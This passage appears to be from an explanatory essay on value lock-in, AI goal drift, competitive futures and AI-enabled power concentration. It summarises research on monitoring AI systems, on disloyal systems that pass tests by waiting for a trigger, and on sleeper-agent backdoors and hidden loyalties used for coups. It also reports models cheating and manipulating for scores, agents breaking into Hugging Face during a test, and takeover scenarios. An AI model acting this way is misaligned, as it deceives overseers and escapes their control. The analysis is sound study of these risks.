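It is also hard to tell whether a judge has drifted or learned something. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect drift if a judge's conclusions plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly, or if they depend on something the judges themselves think irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments. They also suggest giving a less-informed copy an accurate summary of the informed judge's reasoning. If the copy is confident that the judge has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken, the judge has probably drifted. This test is better at detecting change than error. Many people in 1700 would have confidently rejected a fair summary of modern views on religious freedom, but their rejection would be poor evidence that those views are wrong.

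People who test AI systems today have the same difficulty over much shorter periods. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have no agreed criterion for goal drift. They can't yet reliably tell a system that changes its priorities because of new military intelligence from one that has misunderstood what its commander wants.

If the judges could not agree, a cautious institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if not the best. It could also train simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the others. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy, or all technological and social change, to prevent new dilemmas. Even an incoherent set of values might survive if nobody examined it closely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if moral reflection leads everyone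 to the same goal, only institutions that refused to reflect could keep different aims.

### Keeping the motive

An institution also needs AI systems whose goal is to carry out the judges' decisions. The simplest safeguard is to reset them often. Suppose a system that starts with this goal has an independent 0.1% chance of drifting from it each day. If it were never reset, it would almost certainly drift eventually, but if the institution resets it every night, the chance that it has drifted by the end of any given day stays at 0.1%. With a million such systems, about 1,000 would still drift every day, so the institution would also need a way to stop a small number of drifted systems from doing serious harm.

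Some jobs also require more continuous learning than frequent resets allow. For a long research project, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving a trusted AI system only the extra skills it needs for the research, then testing the result. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject would then have to approve each new design. They might not understand every detail, but they could block anything that looked dangerous.

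The institution would keep retesting its systems in simulations, including staged crises in which a disloyal system would have a chance to do damage. If the testers were as capable as the system they were testing, they could notice any flaw in the simulation that might reveal the test. But a disloyal system could still pass every test by waiting for a signal the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, and misbehaving only when an outsider supplied it.

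One remedy is to supervise a system closely whenever it receives an input unlike any in its tests. Another is to examine its internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman compare this to judging a person's character by holding thousands of conversations with unlimited digital copies of that person, under different conditions, while monitoring the brain for signs of lying. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices for understandable AI could achieve a high degree of transparency. If AI systems can suffer, such tests and resets might be seriously immoral, but an unscrupulous ruler might use them anyway.

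### Immortal rulers and designed successors

MacAskill describes three further ways people's values could last: the people might not die, might design successors who agree with them, or might alter their own minds.

He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely. Every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could then have been a copy of him. One difficulty, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note, is that copies of one person might come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Copies of Stalin seem unlikely to have shared power willingly.

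An immortal ruler's values could also change, because immortality prevents only the changes that come from replacing a ruler. People's values change with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. A ruler who lived for 10,000 years would have far more time to change than one who died at 80.

If a ruler could choose what their successors wanted, those successors could preserve the ruler's values. MacAskill thinks that most future minds will probably be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator would then need no secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime. Values could also become fixed without a dictator if every generation designed the next to share the prevailing morality. The physicist Max Planck thought science usually advances when older scientists die and younger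 ones with better ideas replace them. MacAskill worries that moral progress may work the same way, and that designed successors would therefore stop it.

Small copying errors would still add up if each generation were modelled on the last. If 99% of the founders' values survived each step, only about 37% would remain after 100 generations. Designing every generation from a stored original would keep the loss at 1%, but the institution would have to interpret the original correctly every time.

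Self-modification could make the values of living people permanent. MacAskill imagines a religious zealot who makes their faith immune to evidence, or a political extremist who proves their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Ordinary people might feel pressure to do something similar. Some changes would be self-sustaining, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep that wish. But self-modification of this kind requires a very detailed understanding of minds, and a mistake could be as hard to undo as the intended change. For example, someone who accidentally made themselves certain of the wrong doctrine would see no reason to correct it.

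MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. That estimate also includes other causes, such as one group gaining global power.

### What learning might do to an aim

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their arguments about preserving information are solid, but they are somewhat less certain about alignment and value drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

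One reason to doubt that an aim could be kept unchanged is that a mind may not store its aims separately from its knowledge. If an AI system stored its values separately, an institution could protect them while the rest of the system learned. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence can't work this way. A mind faces too many possibilities to calculate the value of each, so it needs values to pick out what is relevant. Language models absorb such values from human writing along with their knowledge.

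If Heylighen is right, an institution can't be sure that updating a system's knowledge will leave its values unchanged. It could still save and restore the whole mind, so the judges might be safe. The objection is stronger against systems that have to learn on the job. He also thinks that language models have no goals of their own and get their goals from users' instructions. An institution that relied on these models would have to guard the instructions as carefully as the models.

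An aim can also fail because the ideas it depends on turn out to be wrong. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its goal may no longer have a definite meaning.

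De Blanc tested a possible solution on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five positions. His program looked for the translation between the old and new models that made their predictions about the agent's movements and observations agree most closely. In the best of ten attempts, the old right-hand end matched the new one, so the agent would still go there. The new middle position matched each of the old inner positions about equally.

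The result looks sensible, but the method would work less well for a different goal. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the same translation would make the new middle position worth about half as much as the second. Nobody chose that value, because nobody knew the middle position existed. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models of the world. An institution that wanted to protect species could face a similar problem, since biologists already disagree about where one species ends and another begins.

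The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that an aim could be kept unchanged. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he says MacAskill infers permanently stable values from immortal AI systems. Hanson thinks human culture already lets values change enormously, and he doubts that AI makes drift a special problem. He has also argued that large organisations and software systems tend to rot, becoming harder to adapt as they age. Restoring an old version of a system would undo its accumulated changes, but that version might suit a changed world badly.

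An institution that refused new ideas could keep its aim but become worse at achieving it. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) notes that new tasks and tools keep appearing after developers freeze a model's weights, so an agent used for a long time must keep learning. But *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) warns that agents that update their own models, memories, tools or working methods may change in ways nobody intended.

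How dangerous it is to stay ignorant depends on whether there are rivals. Japan almost entirely gave up guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government without rivals could stay ignorant more safely, but it would still have to deal with anything its old knowledge didn't cover, such as a new disease in the species it was protecting.

### Experiments on goal drift

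Researchers have begun to measure how well language-model agents keep to a goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent to pursue a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received invented news stories and emails that encouraged a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered it to switch. The drift score measured how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. A fall from 80% without pressure to 60% with it, for example, scored 0.2.

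When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit ended with scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling the agents that their assigned goal was their only one greatly reduced the drift.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions without a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks afterwards in all 240 runs, including those with 64 quarters of pursuing profit. It sometimes failed to sell a few of the old stocks, however. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

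The team then looked for the cause. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most drift scores fell. When they replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests the agents were copying their own past behaviour rather than losing track of distant instructions, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If so, frequent resets should help, because they remove the behaviour an agent might copy.

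Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that every newer model they tested, when working on its own, kept to its goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. But when a newer model took over from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted, it often continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This supports restoring the original system instead of letting each system take over from the last.

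Menon and colleagues also changed some agents' instructed goal halfway through, from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. This kind of persistence would be as troublesome as drift for an institution that wanted to correct a mistaken aim.

Agents may also drift towards values they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks, with ten runs of each experiment. When they told GPT-5 mini to put efficiency before security, but the code contained comments in favour of security, its violation rate rose from zero to 100% by the ninth task. It drifted far less when the instructions favoured security and the comments favoured efficiency. An aim might therefore last longer if developers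 trained it into a system instead of writing it in the instructions. But training did not fully protect values either, as similar pressure led Grok Code Fast 1 to violate privacy despite instructions to protect it.

Agents can now stay on task for hours when nobody is trying to divert them. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build video games from scratch, with an average of about 1,000 model calls per run. An AI reviewer judged that between 96% and 100% of the sampled actions still served the task. On the largest projects, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% by the last quarter of the run, but all its sampled actions still served the goal. Most departures were sensible adaptations, such as adding features approved later.

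Longer runs can go wrong in other ways. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Capable models usually made a profit, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. These agents lost the ability to run the business, which is different from a change of aim, and an institution would have to guard against both problems.

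None of these experiments covers anything near a million years, and a record without failures can't rule out a low failure rate, whether for an agent or a regime. An agent with a 1.25% chance of failing each run would still get through 240 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. Showing with similar confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure. An institution with cheap AI could run that many, but only in situations its testers had thought to simulate.

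The tests also differ from what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose. Most measured whether single agents followed written instructions, often under deliberate pressure, and none included restored judges or a hierarchy of supervisors. They are good evidence that drift happens and that its size depends heavily on the model and its instructions, but they provide little evidence about how often a whole institution would fail.

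### If alignment fails

All these methods assume that somebody can give an AI system the intended aim. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. It would only need AI about as capable as people, and it could study each system for as long as it liked, because it could ban faster-moving rivals. It could also accept a system that shared its values closely but not exactly. They think this version could probably be solved with enough time and effort, but nobody has solved it yet.

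A partial failure could be hard to notice. If the original system had misunderstood its aim, error correction would preserve the misunderstanding, which would last longer in an institution that was better at preventing change. Each restored judge would repeat the mistake, and testers copied from the same original might see nothing wrong.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world if alignment failed completely. People would then no longer be able to choose the aim, but the AI's aim might still last, since an AI system could copy itself, restore earlier versions and test its successors for its own purposes. It would also have to solve the alignment problem, because it would need successors and helpers that shared its aim. If it could not, it would be no better than people at keeping one aim in place.

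## Futures that nobody controls

If no person or AI system ever became dominant, or none could keep to one aim for long, competition among many agents might determine the course of life. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. A compromise between the leading powers doesn't count, because they would have agreed to it, and neither does a future with elections and markets that somebody set up on purpose.

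Assadi's main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, so few people would have chosen the change, but nobody in the Stone Age could have organised a worldwide decision about it. The same competition started the land clearing that has since helped halve the mass of the world's plants.

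### Selection against what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom asked what competition might do to digital minds that can copy and redesign themselves. In one of his scenarios, the minds become more efficient by replacing parts of themselves with standard modules for particular tasks, until nothing conscious is left. The economy keeps growing with nobody to enjoy it. This could happen only if consciousness is unnecessary for useful work, and nobody knows whether it is.

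In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but give up humour, music, games and friendship. Bostrom suggests that some of these pastimes evolved because they are hard-to-fake signs of health and intelligence, like a peacock's tail. Digital minds might prove their abilities with less effort by letting an inspector examine them. Minds that put no time or resources into play would then have an advantage over those that did.

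Even a small advantage matters if it lasts. Suppose minds that reinvest everything increase their resources by 20% a year, while minds that spend a tenth of their income on play increase theirs by 18%. If the playful minds start with 99% of all resources, the reinvesting minds catch up in about 270 years. After 1,000 years, the playful minds have about one part in 200,000 of the total.

A government could cancel this advantage by taxing the other minds a tenth of their income. But if one region refused to do so, its economy would outgrow the rest. Bostrom concluded that, under some conditions, only a policy coordinated at the highest level could prevent the loss of what people value, and that this would require some kind of singleton.

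The conclusion depends on play being costly. If play took a thousandth of a mind's income instead of a tenth, the others would need about 28,000 years to catch up. If it made minds more inventive, it might survive without protection. Exact copying would stop new types of mind from arising by accident, but if anyone had ever built a type that reinvested everything, that type would still spread.

### Three ways to stop the competition

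Assadi considers three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, and a defensive advantage large enough for each power to ignore the others.

Like Bostrom, Assadi thinks the long growth in the size of political units may be a reason to expect a world government, but adds that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government could form by consent or by conquest, and faster economic growth in one country might make conquest possible. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. The 95% figure seems too high, because if the ratio of the country's output to everyone else's rose by the same factor as Britain's did, its share would reach about 76%. Even a country with 95% of world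 output might not be able to conquer states with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would.

Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the best places. They enforced the rules themselves. States have a harder time, partly because they hide their strengths from one another and can't guarantee that they will keep their promises later. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed land, but the land would make that country stronger, and it might then demand the rest.

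One proposal for enforcing agreements between rivals is for each side to hand over a large deposit that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Another is for the rivals to jointly build robots that enforce it, but one side might sabotage the design. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write innocent-looking software for a nuclear inspection that would secretly accept fake warheads as real. The winning program did this by changing how much of the measurement it compared. Some writers expect AI systems to coordinate far better than people because they could read each other's code. Assadi replies that systems like today's may understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains.

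Anyone who assigns probabilities to these possibilities can calculate a minimum chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi doesn't supply numbers. If the three failures had probabilities of 60%, 50% and 50%, the minimum would be 15%. These probabilities assume that humanity doesn't die out or lose power to uncontrolled AI first, so a 10% chance of such a catastrophe would lower the minimum to 13.5%. Without that adjustment, someone who thought the three failures equally likely would have to put each below about 22% to get a minimum below 1%.

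The product is a true minimum only if competition is certain to prevail once all three safeguards fail, as Assadi acknowledges. There is some reason to doubt this. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably put them at an economic disadvantage. Assadi answers that people can make such choices now because they live far above subsistence and because technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate inefficient habits. Both conditions could end. If wealth stopped growing while populations kept rising, people would have less to spare, and if invention stopped, there would be enough time for competition to eliminate those habits.

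The formula also leaves out foresight. A world government could stop unwanted competition and still fail to get the future it chose because it misjudged the consequences of its policies. Assadi sets this problem aside, but it makes the chance that humanity fails to choose its future higher than the chance that it fails to coordinate.

### A race to settle space

Competition might be fiercest over unclaimed territory. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who send small craft, or "seeds", to other stars. Each seed that survives the journey grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star system, so whoever arrives first keeps it. Hanson also assumes that settlers want different things and that colonies are free to pursue them.

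Suppose a colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds and two of them found new colonies. Its descendants double in number every generation, so some can launch earlier or aim further and still leave descendants, even though they lose more seeds. They get ahead and become the new frontier, and others can overtake them in the same way. This stops only when each colony founds one new colony on average, because going any faster would then make the line die out. After enough generations, the frontier belongs to settlers who value whatever keeps them there, regardless of what the first settlers wanted.

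Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Settlers would use up anything that supported rapid growth and hurry on, so they might leave systems that offered only slow growth untouched. The race would still leave little room for stable, long-lasting civilisations.

The model works only over many generations. *Space races* points out that settlers who travel very long distances at each step go through few generations, which may weaken the evolutionary pressure. Suppose one line of settlers leaves 1% more colonies per generation than another. It would have about 10⁴³ times as many colonies after 10,000 short hops, but only 3% more after three long journeys.

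Settlers with other aims could also copy the racers at first, travelling as fast as possible until no empty systems remained within reach, and only then start building the society they wanted. If carrying the instructions for that society slowed a seed by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over 10 billion light years. The racers could not extend this lead indefinitely, because the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach. However, the settlers would have to keep their original aim for billions of years while behaving as if they had a different one.

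The model also leaves out cooperation between colonies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), what the settlers are like depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If our descendants agreed on rules before the first seeds left and could build those rules into every seed, the race might never start.

### When institutions stop needing people

Competition could also take control away from people on Earth, without a war or a plot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, as a dictator depends on soldiers and tax collectors, so they can't neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society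 so far has had it.

AI could end companies' and governments' dependence on people through a series of individually reasonable decisions. A company that replaces its managers with better AI systems outcompetes one that does not, and a government that raises most of its revenue from automated firms has less reason to listen to workers. When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in others, since wealth buys political influence and AI-made culture shapes what voters want. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI system seeking power.

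Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' labour and taxes. Such states are often less democratic. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. That suggests strong institutions can survive when citizens lose economic leverage, at least when the state still needs people to run its ministries and army.

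At first the loss might be only relative. Suppose people's income starts at 90% of the total and grows by 2% a year, while income that AI systems control grows by 30%. After 20 years, people are about 49% richer, but their share has fallen to about 7%. The loss becomes absolute if they can no longer secure basic needs, for example because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. Something similar happened to horses and mules on American farms, whose number fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 as tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people own property and can vote, and they would have some time to use both advantages before they lost them.

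The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People are only onlookers in these scenarios, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. Workers displaced by AI may also be better at organising than earlier ones, because many are highly skilled. Jedlička expects the effects to vary between countries, since the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI in very different ways.

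He calls one possible result a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI rather than its arrival. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough people came to believe that AI was about to take over, they might take drastic action. That action might prevent the takeover and so make the prediction false, or it might fail.

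These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but the historical cases are less reassuring than they look. The loom-breakers lost. Strikes work when employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. They also expect that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt. Resistance would therefore have to succeed while institutions still depended on people. Differences between countries would give resistance more chances, but those differences might not last if the countries that automated fastest could overpower the others or buy them out.

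Jedlička concedes that a decline could continue for years before a revolt, that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power, and that humanity's past escapes don't guarantee future ones. Even a successful revolt might not bring control. If two rival movements fought over AI and neither got what it wanted, the result would be another future that nobody had chosen.

### Powers that can hold their ground

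In a middle case between rule by one agent and open competition, several powers survive because none can conquer the others. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Hunter-gatherers there kept their way of life without any treaty while farmers took over the mainland, because for a long time nobody could reach them by ship.

The larger the defensive advantage, the smaller a power can be and still be safe. If an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win, a power with 5% of the world's resources is safe from one with 45%. If the attacker needs only three times as much, the smaller power needs more than 15% to be safe from the same rival.

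Other star systems may be much easier to defend than countries. An invader would have to carry its weapons and fuel through space for years, while the defender could use the energy of an entire star and spend centuries preparing. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if this advantage is strong enough, the first owners could keep their systems indefinitely. They might trade or give away some of them, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one. An early scramble for territory could therefore have permanent effects even if nobody controlled the outcome.

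That first division might be very unequal. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unowned resources in the solar system, where about a billion times as much solar energy is available as reaches Earth. The country or company could then outgrow everyone else without fighting. A defensive advantage would not undo this and might protect the winner. The essay considers delaying large-scale settlement and mining in space to keep other options open.

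Whether defence would win is also uncertain. Drawing on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, the philosopher Émile Torres argued in Nautilus that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. In this account, scattered settlers might evolve into different species with different aims, and no common authority could keep the peace between them. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this view largely flawed and warns that such arguments might delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

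Even if a star system is hard to conquer, its defenders might be unable to protect the life in it. Each kilogram of a projectile travelling at half the speed of light carries as much energy as about 3 million tonnes of TNT. If an attacker launched one from 10 light years away, defenders who saw the launch would have ten years' warning. At 99% of the speed of light, they would have about five weeks. Machines scattered around the star might survive such an attack, but a planet full of plants and animals couldn't move out of the way.

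### Commands that arrive too late

Nothing can travel faster than light, so distance also limits how far a single ruler could give orders.

| Where the message goes from Earth | Shortest time to get an answer |
|---|---|
| The opposite side of Earth | 0.13 seconds |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes |
| The nearest star beyond the Sun | 8.5 years |
| The far edge of the Milky Way | about 150,000 years |

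Communication delays hardly matter on Earth. Even to an AI system that thought a thousand times as fast as a person, the wait for an answer from the other side of the planet would seem like about two minutes. The Spanish crown governed the Philippines for centuries although letters took months to arrive, but its officials in distant colonies sometimes formally accepted orders without carrying them out.

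A ruler could not manage a crisis at another star, but it could send identical AI systems to every star with the same aim and rules. The systems might then produce much the same result everywhere without further orders. If one drifted from its aim or rules, however, the ruler would learn of it years later and might be unable to defeat it, because the advantage that kept enemies out would also protect the system from correction. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies completely, and after that no group will be able to conquer another or correct its mistakes.

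### One fate without a ruler

An evolutionary future could be as hard to change as a dictatorship. Assadi describes how this might happen if invention eventually stops. Whichever practices gave an advantage at that point could keep giving it indefinitely, and anyone who abandoned them would lose ground. There would be no ruler to overthrow or persuade. This could change only if enough members of that world could agree to stop competing, and by then competition might have changed what they wanted, so that they no longer saw any reason to stop.

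The powers in such a world need not all treat living things the same way. Where star systems are secure from one another, one owner could fill its planets with forests while another took its planets apart. But countries on Earth share one atmosphere and one ocean, so a country that could keep out foreign armies would still be exposed to heat produced elsewhere.

People now use about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If people used 600 times as much power as they do now, from nuclear fusion or power stations in space, the extra heat would equal a tenth of the absorbed sunlight and would probably warm the planet by 15 °C or more. Robot factories that doubled the world's energy use every year would reach that level in just over nine years. If ten equal powers shared the planet, each would gain everything its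 own factories made but bear only about a tenth of the harm from their heat. Machines can also tolerate warmth that would destroy most forests and reefs, so powers that relied on machines might have little reason to stop.

Much of life on Earth can meet the same fate without any single agent being dominant. Cyanobacteria transformed the planet's air without any coordination. The ten powers could still choose a different outcome if they agreed to limit their heat, as governments agreed to phase out the gases that destroy ozone. Each power would need to be able to detect cheating and punish it without starting a war that did more damage than the heat.

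## Who would hold the control

If anyone gained the power to settle the future, it might not be the person officially in charge. Formal authority over an AI system is a recognised right to command it, which can come from a law, a contract or a majority of the shares. Power over the system belongs to whoever gets their way when people disagree about what it should do. Every British law needs the monarch's approval, but no monarch has refused since 1708, so in practice Parliament decides. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping held no office in the Chinese government, yet his tour of the south restarted the country's market reforms.

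An official can keep their authority over an AI system but lose power over what it does. If they must approve 1,000 of its decisions in an eight-hour day, they have about 29 seconds for each. Even with more time, they might see only the options the system had selected and not understand why it had rejected the others. They could still refuse to approve a decision, but they would rarely know when they should.

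The same could happen to a whole electorate. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described one version in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins, and people accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe. Voters would have real power only if a different result would change those decisions.

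### The AI itself

If alignment fails, an AI system could end up with the power no matter who has the authority. Paul Christiano co-invented the training method that helped make ChatGPT possible and later ran safety at the US government's main AI agency. In lectures published in November, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses.

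His main reason is that developers train models by scoring their work, which teaches the models to seek high scores. They increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Christiano also expects AI to automate AI research within a year or two. In Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Unlike the coin flip, this figure is about what AI could do rather than what it would do.

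Christiano's best evidence is an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. But the agents did not treat people as obstacles, and they had no ambition to take over completely.

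Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives a more sceptical reading. Its two writers, who have spent much of their careers criticising environmental alarmism and claim no expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and worry more about governments and criminals using AI as a tool. But Christiano's argument doesn't depend on volition in any deep sense, because a system trained to get high scores could do enormous damage without wanting anything the way a person does.

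A swarm of AI agents with no larger ambition might overthrow a government only to improve its own test scores. It might have no plan for what came next, so it would end human control without necessarily replacing it.

The AI might not be a single agent either. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) considers a world in which the American and Chinese militaries both depend on misaligned AI. The two sets of systems might have different goals and still cooperate to remove both governments. They would then have to settle their differences, possibly with a result that neither had chosen. AI systems could also gain power without a takeover, through the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

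### Coups that need few people

If developers solved alignment, AI would reliably obey somebody, and the danger would come from the people it obeyed. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use obedient AI to seize control of a country.

Plotters have always needed other people's help. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* (2026) describes a coup as a coordination problem, because plotters must get many people to go along at once. If a plot needs 20 officers and each has an independent 90% chance of going along, the chance that all do is about 12%. But twenty copies of one AI system would probably all obey or all refuse.

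Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. In one, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. This could happen in the open, one department at a time, justified by efficiency or a national emergency. A head of government is best placed to do it, because the army and the civil service already answer to that office.

Another route relies on hidden loyalties. Someone at an AI company, or a spy who had broken into it, could train a system to serve its customers normally but help one person seize power when the opportunity came. If armies and ministries then bought the system, that person would have agents in all of them. AI that builds AI could also pass the loyalty on to later models. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a crude version is possible. They trained models to write safe code when told the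 year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A model that had to recognise a good opportunity for a coup would be harder to build than one that responded to a date, but its hidden behaviour might also be harder for a tester to trigger.

In the remaining route, a few people have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons while everyone else has only older models. This is most likely during an intelligence explosion, when a company's internal systems might be far ahead of anything it has released.

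The table pairs each route with a safeguard that researchers have proposed and a way that safeguard could fail.

| Route | Proposed safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Personally loyal AI workforce | AI that follows the law, with several people's approval for major actions | The leader changes the law or appoints the approvers |
| Hidden loyalties | Independent audits of the model and its training | The auditors rely on AI with the same loyalty |
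| Exclusive access | Several institutions get the same capabilities | Wider access also helps criminals and hostile states |

Suppose an order needs five people's approval, and each has an independent 20% chance of approving an illegal one. The chance that all five approve is about 1 in 3,000. But if the same leader picked all five for their loyalty, the chance could be close to 100%. Requiring several people to agree may therefore offer little protection if one leader can choose all of them.

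AI that follows the law raises a different problem. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be the lawful commander of the army. An army of law-following AIs would have to decide which of them was right, and so would choose the government. Human armies sometimes face the same choice, but their members can disagree with one another, so one mistaken reading of the law is less likely to settle the matter.

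*Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* also suggests giving AI systems different allegiances so that they check each other. That would help against a single plotter, but not in a case like Cotra's example of two misaligned militaries, where systems trained in similar ways might cooperate despite their different allegiances.

### Company leaders, heads of government and states

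In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Most of that risk involves heads of government. In the two most likely routes, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI, or the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes involving only company leaders add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total.

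The figures combine gut estimates with the output of a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Nobody has observed a superintelligence being used to seize power, so there is no record to check the figures against. Small differences in judgment also have large effects when a route has several steps. A four-step route has a 6% chance if someone gives each step 50%, 13% if they give each step 60%, and less than 3% if they give each step 40%. Two reasonable people could easily differ by that much. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises risk figures that look precise and empirical but depend on assumptions few people examine. That criticism applies here, although nonplus states the assumptions and warns that the ranges are wide.

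The 23% also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thought the first 70% likely, and the second 60% likely given the first, would put the overall chance of rule by a few people at about 10%. Someone more pessimistic about alignment would get a lower figure, but only because a misaligned AI might rule instead.

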